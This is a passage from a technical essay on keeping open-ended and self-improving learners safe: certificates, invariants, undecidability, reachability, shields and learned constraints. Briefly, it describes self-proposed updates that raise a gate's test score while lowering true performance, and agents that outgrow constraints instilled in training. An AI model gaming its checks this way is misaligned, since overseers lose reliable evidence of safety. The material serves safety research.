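and the output is acceptable if this is at most a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < u < v such that

Rₜ(Aᵤ) ≤ ε and Rₜ(Aᵥ) > ε

The paper's prose describes an output that looks safe to the current observer, followed by later outputs that turn out to exceed the acceptable risk. The formula, however, uses the observer's beliefs at time t to assess both outputs. The observer therefore already expects the later output to be too dangerous and can leave it out of the certificate. A factory that packs flour today and is scheduled to pack explosives tomorrow satisfies the formula, although it is perfectly predictable. If the observer considers every future output harmless, the formula is never satisfied,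 even if one of those outputs is catastrophic.

A formula closer to the prose would compare two estimates for the same output, Rₜ(Aᵥ) ≤ ε and Rₛ(Aᵥ) > ε, where s is later than t. In this case, the observer has learned by time s that the certificate shouldn't have covered the output. This can happen, but novelty alone doesn't make it likely. If the observer's probabilities are accurate, its estimate for a given output stays the same on average as it learns more, so an estimate of 0.001 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 0.1. An observer's probabilities can be accurate even while its prediction errors grow. For example, the observer of the drawing arm is right to give each unseen stroke a 50 per cent chance. The greater danger is an observer with the wrong model, such as one that omits a particular harm.

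### Guarantees that don't need prediction

We can certify that an agent won't cause some kinds of harm without predicting what it will do. Suppose a robot arm that invents its own routines can reach 0.8 metres, and the nearest person stands behind a fence 2 metres away. The arm won't touch her, even though nobody can predict its thousandth routine.

Engineers call such a condition an *invariant*. It holds at the start and no available action can break it, so it holds after any sequence of actions. The proof must cover every action the arm could take, but it doesn't depend on which ones the arm chooses. It therefore applies even to routines nobody has imagined, including those of a much more inventive arm.

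The proof guarantees safety only if its description of what the arm can do is accurate. The arm might pick up a stick and extend its reach, or throw a cup over the fence while staying inside its permitted space, and a learner that looks for novelty might well discover both. An invariant therefore protects people from the learner's unpredictable choices, but not from the engineer's mistakes about the physics or about how people could be harmed.

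Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend limits of this type, such as sandboxes and rules that should never be violated. They conclude that safety work should come before deployment, and this conclusion doesn't require the stronger claim that no constraint can hold.

### Dangerous discoveries

A physical limit is much less useful when the danger comes from information. A printer moves in much the same way whether it prints a bread recipe or instructions for making a toxin. A sealed computer could keep both from getting out, but people build discovery systems because they want to read the results.

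Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find, possibly including better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and share, which probably slows progress badly. Neither society has a simple rule for telling useful discoveries from harmful ones in advance.

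However, someone could check each discovery after the system makes it and before anyone else sees it, which requires judging a finished output rather than predicting it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) describe such a filter in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. A *judge function* examines every output, and the system replaces each rejected output with a default that the judge accepts. If the underlying model always finishes its computation, everything the system releases satisfies the judge, however novel it is.

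As Melo and colleagues point out, the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. A judge for a robot arm may only have to measure a distance, but a judge for discoveries has to assess what people could do with each result, perhaps in combination with results that don't exist yet. Two papers that are harmless separately may together describe a weapon. The argument from novelty regains much of its force here, because judging a discovery requires predicting later ones.

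Learnability helps only a little. Hughes and colleagues note that if people can no longer understand a system's artifacts, they can't oversee it, and it is no longer open-ended for them. But an observer learns only about the features in its loss function. A chemist who learns to predict the yield of each new reaction may learn nothing about its toxicity. A long harmless record is also weak evidence of safety, because an open-ended search can overlook simple possibilities. Hughes and colleagues give an example from Go, where researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of the superhuman program AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

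### What undecidability shows

A separate argument against guarantees comes from the theory of computation. *Rice's theorem* states that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, such as ever taking a forbidden action. The only exceptions are properties that all programs have or that none have.

No safety verifier can be right about every program, because a program can refer to its own code. For any proposed verifier, a programmer can write a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code, takes the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". The verifier is wrong about this program either way.

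*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that, for a rule of the form "never do this", running an unsafe program for long enough confirms the violation, but no finite run confirms that a program will stay safe forever. In one example, a program checks the even numbers greater than 2 in turn and takes the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying that it is safe means proving the conjecture.

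These results concern verifiers that must be right about every program. Many individual programs are easy to certify, for instance those that contain no instruction for the forbidden action. A gatekeeper can therefore admit only programs that it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some safe ones. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions before they run in an operating system's kernel, works this way. Designers can also build systems from parts already proven safe. Melo and colleagues show that combining such parts through operations that preserve the desired property gives infinitely many systems guaranteed to have it.

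*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that no design can maximise both generality and the ability to certify safety. It argues that no algorithm can certify a system that can run arbitrary computations and modify itself without limit. That may be true of the system's behaviour as a whole, but an engineer can know that a bolted-down arm can't cross a room without verifying everything else the system does. This holds even if the learner controlling the arm is an arbitrary program, as long as the engineer can check the bolts and the learner can't undo them.

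Refusing whatever can't be proved safe may still exclude much that is safe. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule that admits a machine only if it contains no forbidden action. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. If a generator produces increasingly complex policies, such a rule could reject most of the harmless ones.

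Difficult cases seem to be rare unless someone looks for them. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running the programs for 128 steps exposed every violation among those he could classify. But a learner that improves by getting past a gate doesn't produce random programs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that when agents propose updates to themselves, no gate that always reaches a decision can approve every improvement and reject every other update.

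A guarantee becomes possible again if the gate considers a limited number of proposals and tests each for a limited time, but the guarantee covers only the score on those tests. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score while lowering the true one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists preserving safety through a long series of updates among its open problems.

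### Creativity and control

A designer who knows exactly which outcomes to avoid may still not know how to steer an open-ended search away from them. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a fundamental tension between creativity and control. They distinguish three levels at which the designer's intentions can go wrong. The *ideal objective* is what the designer wants, including safety. The *explicit incentives* are the pressures the designer builds into the search. The *agent incentives* are whatever the resulting agents pursue.

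In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward something close to what they want, such as accuracy in a classifier. In an open-ended search, their incentives are more like guesses about which conditions will eventually produce the result they want. POET's walker, for example, came to walk upright because a copy of it had trained on another course, so it is hard to say which rule a designer would change to get a different gait.

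Ecoffet and colleagues apply the three levels to biological evolution, as if its ideal objective had been beneficial intelligence. Its explicit incentive was survival and reproduction, not intelligence. The humans it produced have their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire. These once served survival and reproduction, but people now use birth control, and in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

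Ecoffet and colleagues welcome part of this divergence. They argue that justice, art and much else of value exist because humans don't devote themselves entirely to reproduction. Most safety research tries to keep an agent's incentives close to the designer's, but the designer of an open-ended search may want agents to outgrow their original incentives. This is a problem for a safety constraint that works through training, because an agent that outgrows its other incentives may also outgrow its reluctance to violate the constraint. An external limit on the agent's actions doesn't depend on its incentives in the same way.

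The evidence on how well people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. For computer searches, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random seeds, and measuring how far the copies diverge. If the copies all produce similar agents, the designer has some basis for predicting the outcome. Their paper offers few confident recommendations beyond such experiments.

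In *Alignment Newsletter #115*, Rohin Shah responded that safety work on open-ended search would probably look much like the work on powerful systems trained by deep reinforcement learning. He thought the same problems would need solving, though their difficulty would differ. Sheth and colleagues, by contrast, consider the challenges qualitatively different.

Shah is largely right about the systems built so far. The mouse that ran to the corner learned the wrong goal from a fixed set of mazes, and POET and AdA also work within limits that their designers set. For a system without such limits, some of the problems become problems of defining the constraint. A limit on average cost requires a distribution of tasks, and a limit that must hold in every environment requires a defined set of environments. If nobody can specify the distribution or set, the constraint has no definite meaning, and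 a better learning algorithm won't fix that.

### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended systems face an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty, where speed is the rate at which new artifacts appear. Their weaker version is that no system can maximise all three at once, which is plausible but also true of many other combinations of desirable things. Their stronger version is that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

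They offer no proof of the stronger version, and the bolted-down arm is a counterexample. It can draw faster and invent stranger routines without getting any closer to the person behind the fence. Giving up safety doesn't necessarily make agents more successful either. In safety-maze, PLR produced agents that were both unsafe and unsuccessful.

The case for a trade-off is much stronger when safety depends on review. Suppose reviewers can check 100 outputs a day and the system produces 1,000. The operators can release 900 unchecked, slow the system to a tenth of its speed, or make the outputs so similar that one check covers ten of them. Each option sacrifices some safety, speed or novelty, but hiring more reviewers or automating some of the checks would increase review capacity and make the trade-off less severe.

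Sheth and colleagues cite the agent platform OpenClaw as evidence. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its registry of add-on skills grew to over 5,400 and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. This is consistent with the registry growing faster than it could be reviewed, but without a comparable registry that grew more slowly, it doesn't show that rapid growth caused the vulnerabilities.

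*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) proposes a different trilemma for societies of AI agents. It argues that they can't keep evolving, remain completely isolated and stay safe all at once, because information about safety constraints inevitably decays in a closed system. It proposes giving up isolation and letting in outside feedback and oversight. Decay is a reasonable worry if the constraints exist only in memories that the agents keep rewriting, but a rule stored where the agents can't change it doesn't decay, however long they remain isolated.

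Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination isn't evidence of safety, in reply to researchers who expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. This is a fair reply, since agents can also coordinate on something harmful. Other researchers value open-ended methods because they make systems more robust, as ACCEL did for the mouse. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but warn that the same methods may produce failures that are harder to predict.

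They have more trouble answering sceptics who doubt that anyone can constrain an open-ended system without destroying its usefulness. They reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions on development. But if no constraint worked, the analysis would only confirm this, and their own argument about certificates would support the sceptics if it were sound. Invariants are a better answer, because some hold whatever the learner invents and still leave it plenty of room for invention. The strength of that answer depends on how many harms engineers can describe as states the system must never enter.

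## Forbidden outcomes, reachability and shields

The fence around the robot arm works because its designer started from an outcome to prevent rather than from the arm's task. Control engineers have a general method for doing this. They specify the harmful states, work out which other states inevitably lead to them, and block any action that would take the machine into any of these states. No step uses the machine's goal, so the method is the most direct candidate for a task-independent constraint.

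### States that have failed and states that will

The *failure set* contains the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a car touching a wall. Avoiding only these states is not enough. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed hasn't hit anything, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can still make a later catastrophe unavoidable.

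The *backward reachable tube* consists of the failure set and every state from which the system can no longer avoid it. A *safe set* is a set of states outside the failure set where the system can remain indefinitely if it takes the right actions. The largest safe set is everything outside the tube.

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall and can brake but not steer. At speed v and deceleration b, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s, that is 25 metres on a dry road, where b is 8 m/s², and 50 metres on a wet road, where b is 4 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from the wall, is therefore safe on the dry road but cannot avoid the wall on the wet one. To be safe at that distance on the wet road, it could go no faster than about 15.5 m/s.

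The wall is in the same place on both roads, so the rule "do not hit the wall" applies to both, but the set of states that the car has to avoid differs between them. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) stresses this difference because a constraint inferred from an expert's behaviour can turn out to be that set, the backward reachable tube, which suits only the expert's own dynamics.

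### Computing the tube

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a standard way to find the tube. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, begin with a function l that measures the distance to the failure set and is negative inside it. The value of a state x is then

V(x) = max over controls of (min over time of l)

V(x) is the closest the system ever comes to failure, starting from x, under the controls that keep it farthest away. The car on the dry road has a value of 5, because it can stop 5 metres short of the wall. On the wet road the value is −20, because the car would need another 20 metres to stop. The tube consists of the states with negative values.

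This value, unlike the total cost in a CMDP, depends only on the worst moment of the run, so nothing that happens later can improve it.

The computation works backwards from the failure set. Each state's value starts as l. For every state, the algorithm then finds the action that leads to the highest value one short time step later, and keeps the lower of that value and l. Each repetition extends the horizon by one step. On the wet road at 20 metres per second, a one-second horizon shows that a car within 18 metres of the wall cannot avoid hitting it. The distance grows to 32 metres with two seconds, 42 with three, 48 with four and 50 with five. By then the car has stopped, so a longer horizon changes nothing. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version of this procedure.

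The method can also allow for forces that nobody controls, such as wind or varying friction. Qadri and colleagues describe this as a game in which the controller steers away from failure while a disturbance pushes toward it. If the disturbance can vary the car's braking deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s², the worst case is 4, and the tube at 20 metres per second is 50 metres long. This tube is valid on both roads, but it makes the car brake 25 metres earlier than necessary on the dry one. PAIRED's adversary, which pushes on the joints of a hopper, would fit the same game if its forces had a known limit.

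Exact computation is practical only for systems with few dimensions. Wang, Cohen and colleagues use a car with five dimensions: two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. A grid with 50 values per dimension has about 310 million points. For POET's walker, the angles and speeds of the four joints make eight dimensions, or about 39 trillion points, and including the terrain would add more. Wang, Cohen and colleagues recommend learned approximations for such systems, but a neural network that approximates V can put the edge of the tube in the wrong place.

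### From a safety formula to a shield

The tube shows which states to avoid, and a shield keeps the learner out of them. Shields for reinforcement learning go back to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which builds a shield from a safety formula and an *abstraction*, a coarse model of how the environment can behave.

In one example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The formula requires the level to stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and the valve to hold each setting for at least three seconds. In the abstraction, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open.

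An algorithm turns the formula and the abstraction into a game. At each step the environment picks any water level that the abstraction allows, and then the agent picks a valve setting. The algorithm finds all the positions from which the agent can obey the formula forever, whatever the environment does, and the shield permits only actions that lead to such positions. In the tank, the shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the level to 100. The game has only 602 states, and solving it took less than a second.

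The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or let the agent choose and replace only unsafe choices. In both versions, it blocks an action only if some environment behaviour that the abstraction allows could then force a violation. In a simulation of a car driving around a block, the shielded agent never hit a wall and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

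When the environment is random, requiring zero risk may leave the agent with no permitted action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore blocks an action only if its probability of leading to a violation is too far above that of the safest action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of the process by generating a shield from a model and a safety property. Its tests include grids with lava, like those to which ACCEL kept adding lava tiles. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents earned high rewards early and violated the constraint only a few times. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept entering the lava throughout training.

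### New goals in the same world

Neither the tube nor the shield depends on the reward. A car needs the same 25 metres to stop whether its goal is to deliver parcels or to set a speed record. An autotelic agent in a fixed environment can therefore invent any goal without invalidating the shield. If the agent chooses "hit the wall" as a goal, the shield prevents it from achieving that goal.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for shields that work directly on continuous states, usually called safety filters. With a perfect filter, the agent stays in the largest safe set throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses and even if its policy is untrained or badly trained. The proof assumes that the dynamics don't change and that every episode starts in the safe set.

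A learned policy is much more fragile than a shield when the task changes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), an agent moved a cart while balancing a pole on it. On the original task, the learned policy was perfectly safe without a shield. In longer episodes, the same policy almost always failed without a shield but remained 100 per cent safe with one.

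The shield also has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that an agent may get the reward for an action that the shield has replaced, and then has no reason to stop choosing it. For example, it can learn to accelerate toward every wall and rely on the shield to brake. The teacher in Turchetta and colleagues' method limited the number of rescues to prevent this dependence.

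### New worlds

A generator that changes more than the goal can invalidate the shield:

| Change | Failure set | Backward reachable tube | Existing shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Same | Same | Works as before |
| New starting state | Same | Same | Works if the start is outside the tube |
| New dynamics, such as a wet road | Same | Needs recomputing | Works only if its model allows for the change |
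| New kind of object or harm | May need additions | Needs recomputing | Doesn't protect against what the failure set omits |

A shield can't prevent a crash if the car starts an episode inside the tube. PAIRED's adversary chooses where the agent starts, so it could place the car 30 metres from the wall, moving at 20 metres per second on a wet road. The designer would have to compute the tube for each proposed level and reject any that start the car inside it.

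A shield built for a dry road is dangerous on a wet one, because it lets the car reach points from which it can no longer stop. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won and the shield is no longer required to prevent unsafe outcomes. For example, the guarantee lapses if a hose adds 5 litres a second to the tank, more than the abstraction allows.

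POET's gaps have a maximum width, so an engineer could avoid this problem by treating gap width as part of the state and computing one tube for all widths. Each additional parameter would make the grid many times larger, and any parameters that nobody thought of would still be missing. An autotelic agent can also change its own dynamics in a fixed world, as the robot arm would by picking up a stick. A shield that doesn't model the stick will set the safe distance too short.

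Finally, a shield needs information about where the agent is relative to the forbidden states. In the video game Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues' agent steers a submarine that has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent sees only the screen, but the shield reads depth and oxygen directly from the simulator. A physical robot must instead infer its state from sensors, which can be wrong. A shield that stops a robot from breaking lamps also needs a way to recognise them.

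### Shields that learn the dynamics

When the dynamics are uncertain, a shield can start with cautious assumptions and relax them as it gathers data. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. The train's exact braking power is unknown, so the shield uses a lower bound. As it measures the train's acceleration, it raises the bound and lets the train brake later. For the car at 20 metres per second, raising the bound from 4 to 6 m/s² would shorten the required stopping distance from 50 metres to about 33.

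The experts prove in advance that the controller is safe for every permitted value of the bound. The method also requires that better knowledge never turns a safe state into an unsafe one. Otherwise, new information could mean that the train is already past the last point at which it could brake in time. The condition that the train must not pass the end of its permitted track never changes.

The final guarantee is probabilistic because the measurements are noisy, and it covers only the unknowns that the experts included in the model. If a generator changed the friction between episodes, the shield would have to return to its most cautious bound each time, because measurements from the last track are little help in predicting braking on the next.

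Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, designed a shield for environments that change between episodes. Their simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons and push objects while gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping vary, and the agent isn't given the current values. A neural network trained in advance supplies a set of typical ways the robot might move. The shield fits a weighted mixture of these to the robot's latest movements and uses it to predict what each action will do.

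If the robot is far from any hazard, the shield does nothing. Otherwise it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and subtracts a margin from the predicted distance to the hazard. The method adjusts the margin based on recent prediction errors, so that about 2 per cent of the errors exceed it. The shield then chooses at random among the best of the actions that are still safe with the margin subtracted, or takes the least dangerous action if none is safe.

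During training, the five parameters lay between 0.3 and 1.7. For the final tests, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues drew them from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. They combined the shield with a training method that discourages risky actions. The combination balanced return and safety better than six existing algorithms, even though those had the true parameters. The robot was close enough to a hazard to trigger the shield in 7 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

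The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the one for a fixed world. If δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin, the average cost per step is at most

δ + ε(1 − δ)

where ε depends on how often the shield fails to find a safe action. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.12. If the robot never has a safe action, the bound is 1, which says nothing.

The shield also typically predicts only one or two steps ahead. That may be enough for a robot that can stop almost at once. But a car travelling at 20 metres per second and making ten decisions a second covers only 4 metres in two steps. If it is 30 metres from a wall on a wet road, the shield predicts no collision within those steps, even though the crash is already inevitable. The tube can extend much further from the failure set than such a short prediction covers.

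*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) pairs a learned model with a recovery policy. Once the model was properly calibrated, the method never violated the safety constraint in any test environment. In seven of ten environments, it earned the highest reward of any method with no violations. The need for calibration is a serious limitation for an open-ended learner, because each new world may require fresh calibration, and the agent has to move around in that world to collect the data.

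### Spending a safety budget

Another approach starts from the CMDP's limit on total cost and turns it into a limit on each action. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, calls this method the Constraint Projection Safety Shield. Let B be the cost budget for an episode of T steps, and C the cost so far at step t. The limit on the next action is

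τ = g × (B − C)/(T − t)

The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. When g is 1, a budget of 10 for 100 steps gives a starting limit of 0.1. If the agent has used 8 after 50 steps, the limit falls to 0.04, or to 0.02 in traffic where g is 0.5. When the policy proposes an action that would use more of the budget than the limit allows, the shield substitutes a safer one.

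Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, each with four degrees of change in traffic density and in the behaviour of other cars. On average, adding the shield to the same learned policy reduced the collision rate from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. In the merging task with the greatest change in conditions, the rate fell only from 2.5 to 2.0 per cent, and the unshielded result had a standard deviation of 8.3 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise.

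The proof that the shield respects its limit assumes that an action within the limit always exists. That assumption eventually fails inside the backward reachable tube. The cost in these experiments measures how close the car is to other vehicles or to the edge of the road, so it gives some warning, but not necessarily enough for a car going fast on a slippery surface. The formula for τ is the same in every environment, but Tomashevskiy defined the cost, the traffic signal and the fallback rule separately for each. A generator that produced a fifth kind of road would need a program to define these three automatically.

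In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use a shield that compares the remaining budget with the predicted cost of the rest of the episode, not just of the next step. Their agent infers what kind of task it faces from its recent experience, without further training. The shield then makes actions that are predicted to exceed the budget less likely. An action predicted to exceed it by 1 unit keeps about 37 per cent of its original weight, and one predicted to exceed it by 3 units keeps about 5 per cent.

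After a short period of adaptation, this shield earned a higher return than a strong existing method in four of five benchmarks, with equal or lower average cost in all five. But the agent can still choose an action whose estimated cost is too high. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues describe the estimate as a soft risk signal, not a hard certificate, because it comes from learned models that may be wrong.

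### Forbidden outcomes specified by a picture

Some harms, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to describe with coordinates. *Latent safety filters* use a *world model*, a neural network that compresses camera images into short lists of numbers, called latent states, and predicts how these will change. The filters then compute an approximate backward reachable tube among the latent states.

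Most such filters have a fixed failure set. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change it while the robot is working. The user supplies a picture of an unwanted outcome, such as objects in a part of the table that should stay clear, and the filter treats any state that looks sufficiently similar as a failure. A calibration step on labelled pairs of images sets the similarity threshold. During training, random images from the world model's data serve as the forbidden outcomes.

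Raw similarity between latent states was a poor guide, so a second network learns which differences matter for safety. In a simulation with a car, the filter's own evasive policy kept the car out of the forbidden region in 92.4 per cent of runs that started from a safe state, compared with 83.6 per cent without the second network. A filter trained for one fixed region succeeded in 90.8 per cent of runs on that region, so flexibility did not appear to reduce performance. A flexible filter that knew the car's true position succeeded in 98.8 per cent.

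Agrawal and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table under human control. The objects stayed at least the threshold distance from the forbidden region more than 98 per cent of the time. When the forbidden region lay between two regions that each had a separately trained fixed filter, AnySafe recognised it but the fixed filters did not.

This makes it much easier to add a harm after training, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that the picture resembles something in the world model's training data. Outside that data, the model's predictions can be badly wrong. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the model predicts that a robot will enter an unfamiliar failure region and then suddenly appear somewhere safe. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the robot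 go ahead.

The compression can also discard information that matters for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) warns that a certificate for the latent states doesn't automatically apply to the real system. If the encoder maps an icy road and a dry one to the same latent state, the filter gives both the same stopping distance.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious as the model's predictions get worse. The filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the robot then observes, uses the errors to estimate a range of possible outcomes, and judges an action by the worst outcome in that range. An earlier filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar latent states as unsafe. This is sensible for a robot that does the same job every day, but it could stop an open-ended learner from visiting the states it seeks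 because they have high novelty scores. A filter that responds to observed errors would allow more exploration, although the first serious error may come too late to prevent harm.

### Goals the shield puts out of reach

Oh and colleagues prove that if a shield blocks only actions that would leave the largest safe set, the best policy behind it gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails. Many researchers have assumed that a shield makes an agent worse at its task, but in the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded agents and had no violations during training.

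The theorem compares the agent only with other safe agents, so some self-set goals remain out of reach. The car on the dry road can never achieve "be 20 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second", because any car in that state will crash. A learner that chooses goals by learning progress should soon stop choosing this one, since its success rate stays at zero, but one that prefers goals it has never achieved could keep attempting it indefinitely.

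A shield that is too strict also blocks harmless goals. The cautious 50-metre tube forbids the goal "be 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second", which is safe on the dry road. In the cart and pole experiment, an agent that couldn't leave a small region known to be safe earned the lowest reward because it hardly moved. The full method let the agent leave this region as long as a recovery policy could bring it back, and the agent earned more without any loss of safety.

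Adaptive shields reduce this problem over time, but they can distort a goal generator's measure of learning progress. If the shield raises its estimate of braking power, the agent may start reaching goals it had always failed, and the generator will count the change as progress even though the agent hasn't learned anything. That could still be useful, since it directs practice toward newly available goals.

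A shield can also correct an inflated regret estimate. In the earlier level with a hazard and a safe detour, the estimate stayed high because the agent had once crossed the hazard. With a shield in place from the first episode, the agent never earns the reward for crossing, so the estimate falls to zero as it masters the detour. In PAIRED, the antagonist would need the same shield, or it would keep crossing the hazard and raising the regret estimate.

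A failure set that is too broad can also exclude harmless goals. If an engineer forbids all contact with walls to prevent crashes, a household robot can't paint a wall or hang a picture on one. Forbidding only contact above a certain force would permit both, but the robot would have to measure force, and someone would have to decide how much force the wall can withstand.

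## Constraints learned without a fixed task

Someone would have to specify many limits for a household robot, such as how hard it may press on a wall, and people tend to forget the rules they find obvious. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that must not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If a robot could learn such a rule once from people who follow it, the rule might also hold for goals that nobody has invented yet. Alternatively, a robot could explore under a safety limit before it has any goal, then use what it learned once it has one.

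### Rules inferred from an expert's detours

*Inverse constraint learning* infers a constraint from the behaviour of an expert who respects it. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding one constraint shared by many tasks. Its example is a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going.

A robot can infer constraints from the reward an expert gives up. Suppose the shortest route from the sink to the table crosses a stack of plates, and the expert walks round by the stove. If the task is known to reward speed, the detour suggests that something on the direct route is off limits.

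Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a game between two players. In each round, the policy player trains one policy per task to earn as much reward as possible within the current constraint. The constraint player then looks for the cost function c that most clearly separates these policies from the experts:

maximise over c: Σ [J(πₖ, c) − J(eₖ, c)]

The sum runs over the tasks k. J is the expected total cost of an episode, πₖ is the learner's policy for task k, and eₖ is the expert's. The constraint player also counts the policies from earlier rounds, and it considers only cost functions under which every expert is safe.

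If the first constraint allows everything, the robot walks through the plates, and the constraint player then penalizes this. In the next round, the robot may avoid the plates by passing the window instead of the stove. With only one demonstration, the constraint player can penalize that too, because the expert never went near the window. Training often makes this worse by rewarding some randomness. The learner then occasionally visits every reachable place, and the constraint player does best by forbidding everything the expert didn't do. A second demonstration, in which someone opens the window, shows that the window is safe.

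Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. The experts demonstrated ten tasks with different starts and goals. A network trained on one task inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts in both reward and safety.

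### What carries over to a new goal

Kim and colleagues prove two results about new rewards, both for unchanged dynamics and an unchanged true constraint.

One assumes that the demonstrated tasks and the new task all come independently from the same distribution. With enough demonstrated tasks, the learner's expected cost on a new task is then at most slightly above the expert's. To choose among N candidate constraints for episodes of T steps, with precision ε and a probability δ of error, the number of tasks required is roughly

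ln(N/δ) × (2T/ε)²

For 1,000 candidates, ten steps, a precision of one unit of cost and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 4,000 tasks, ignoring a constant. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, and ten tasks were enough in the maze. The assumption about the distribution is a bigger problem for an autotelic agent, because the goals it invents need not resemble the tasks the experts performed. The guarantee also covers only an average over tasks, so a rare goal could still be very dangerous.

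The other result identifies the true constraint exactly, apart from its scale, so it covers every possible reward. It requires as many expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, so a grid with 100 squares and four actions needs 400. No expert's behaviour may be a mixture of the others', and each expert must have given up some reward because of the constraint.

That last condition is a serious obstacle for self-set goals. If the demonstrated tasks never give the experts a reason to disturb the plates, the fact that they avoid doing so is very little evidence of a constraint. A robot that decides to practise juggling may be the first to have such a reason. Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious, since a learner often has an incentive to visit only some of the states. That assumption is plausible for a robot that does housework, but much less so for one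 that seeks novelty.

### The demonstrator's brakes

Even with ideal demonstrations, the learned constraint may not be the one the expert intended. Qadri and colleagues prove that the method recovers the backward reachable tube, the states from which failure is inevitable, rather than the failure set itself.

The rules "never enter the failure set" and "never enter the tube" allow exactly the same policies. Avoiding the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains the failure set, and a policy that never fails must stay out of the tube, because entering it would lead to failure. The best policy for any reward is therefore the same under both rules, so safe demonstrations cannot show which one the expert was following.

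The game settles on the tube because an unconstrained learner sometimes enters it and the expert never does. A classifier compares how often each of them visits a state. If both act randomly enough to visit every state open to them, the ratio of learner to expert visits is infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. With many tasks, no single expert has to visit every safe state, as long as the experts together cover them all.

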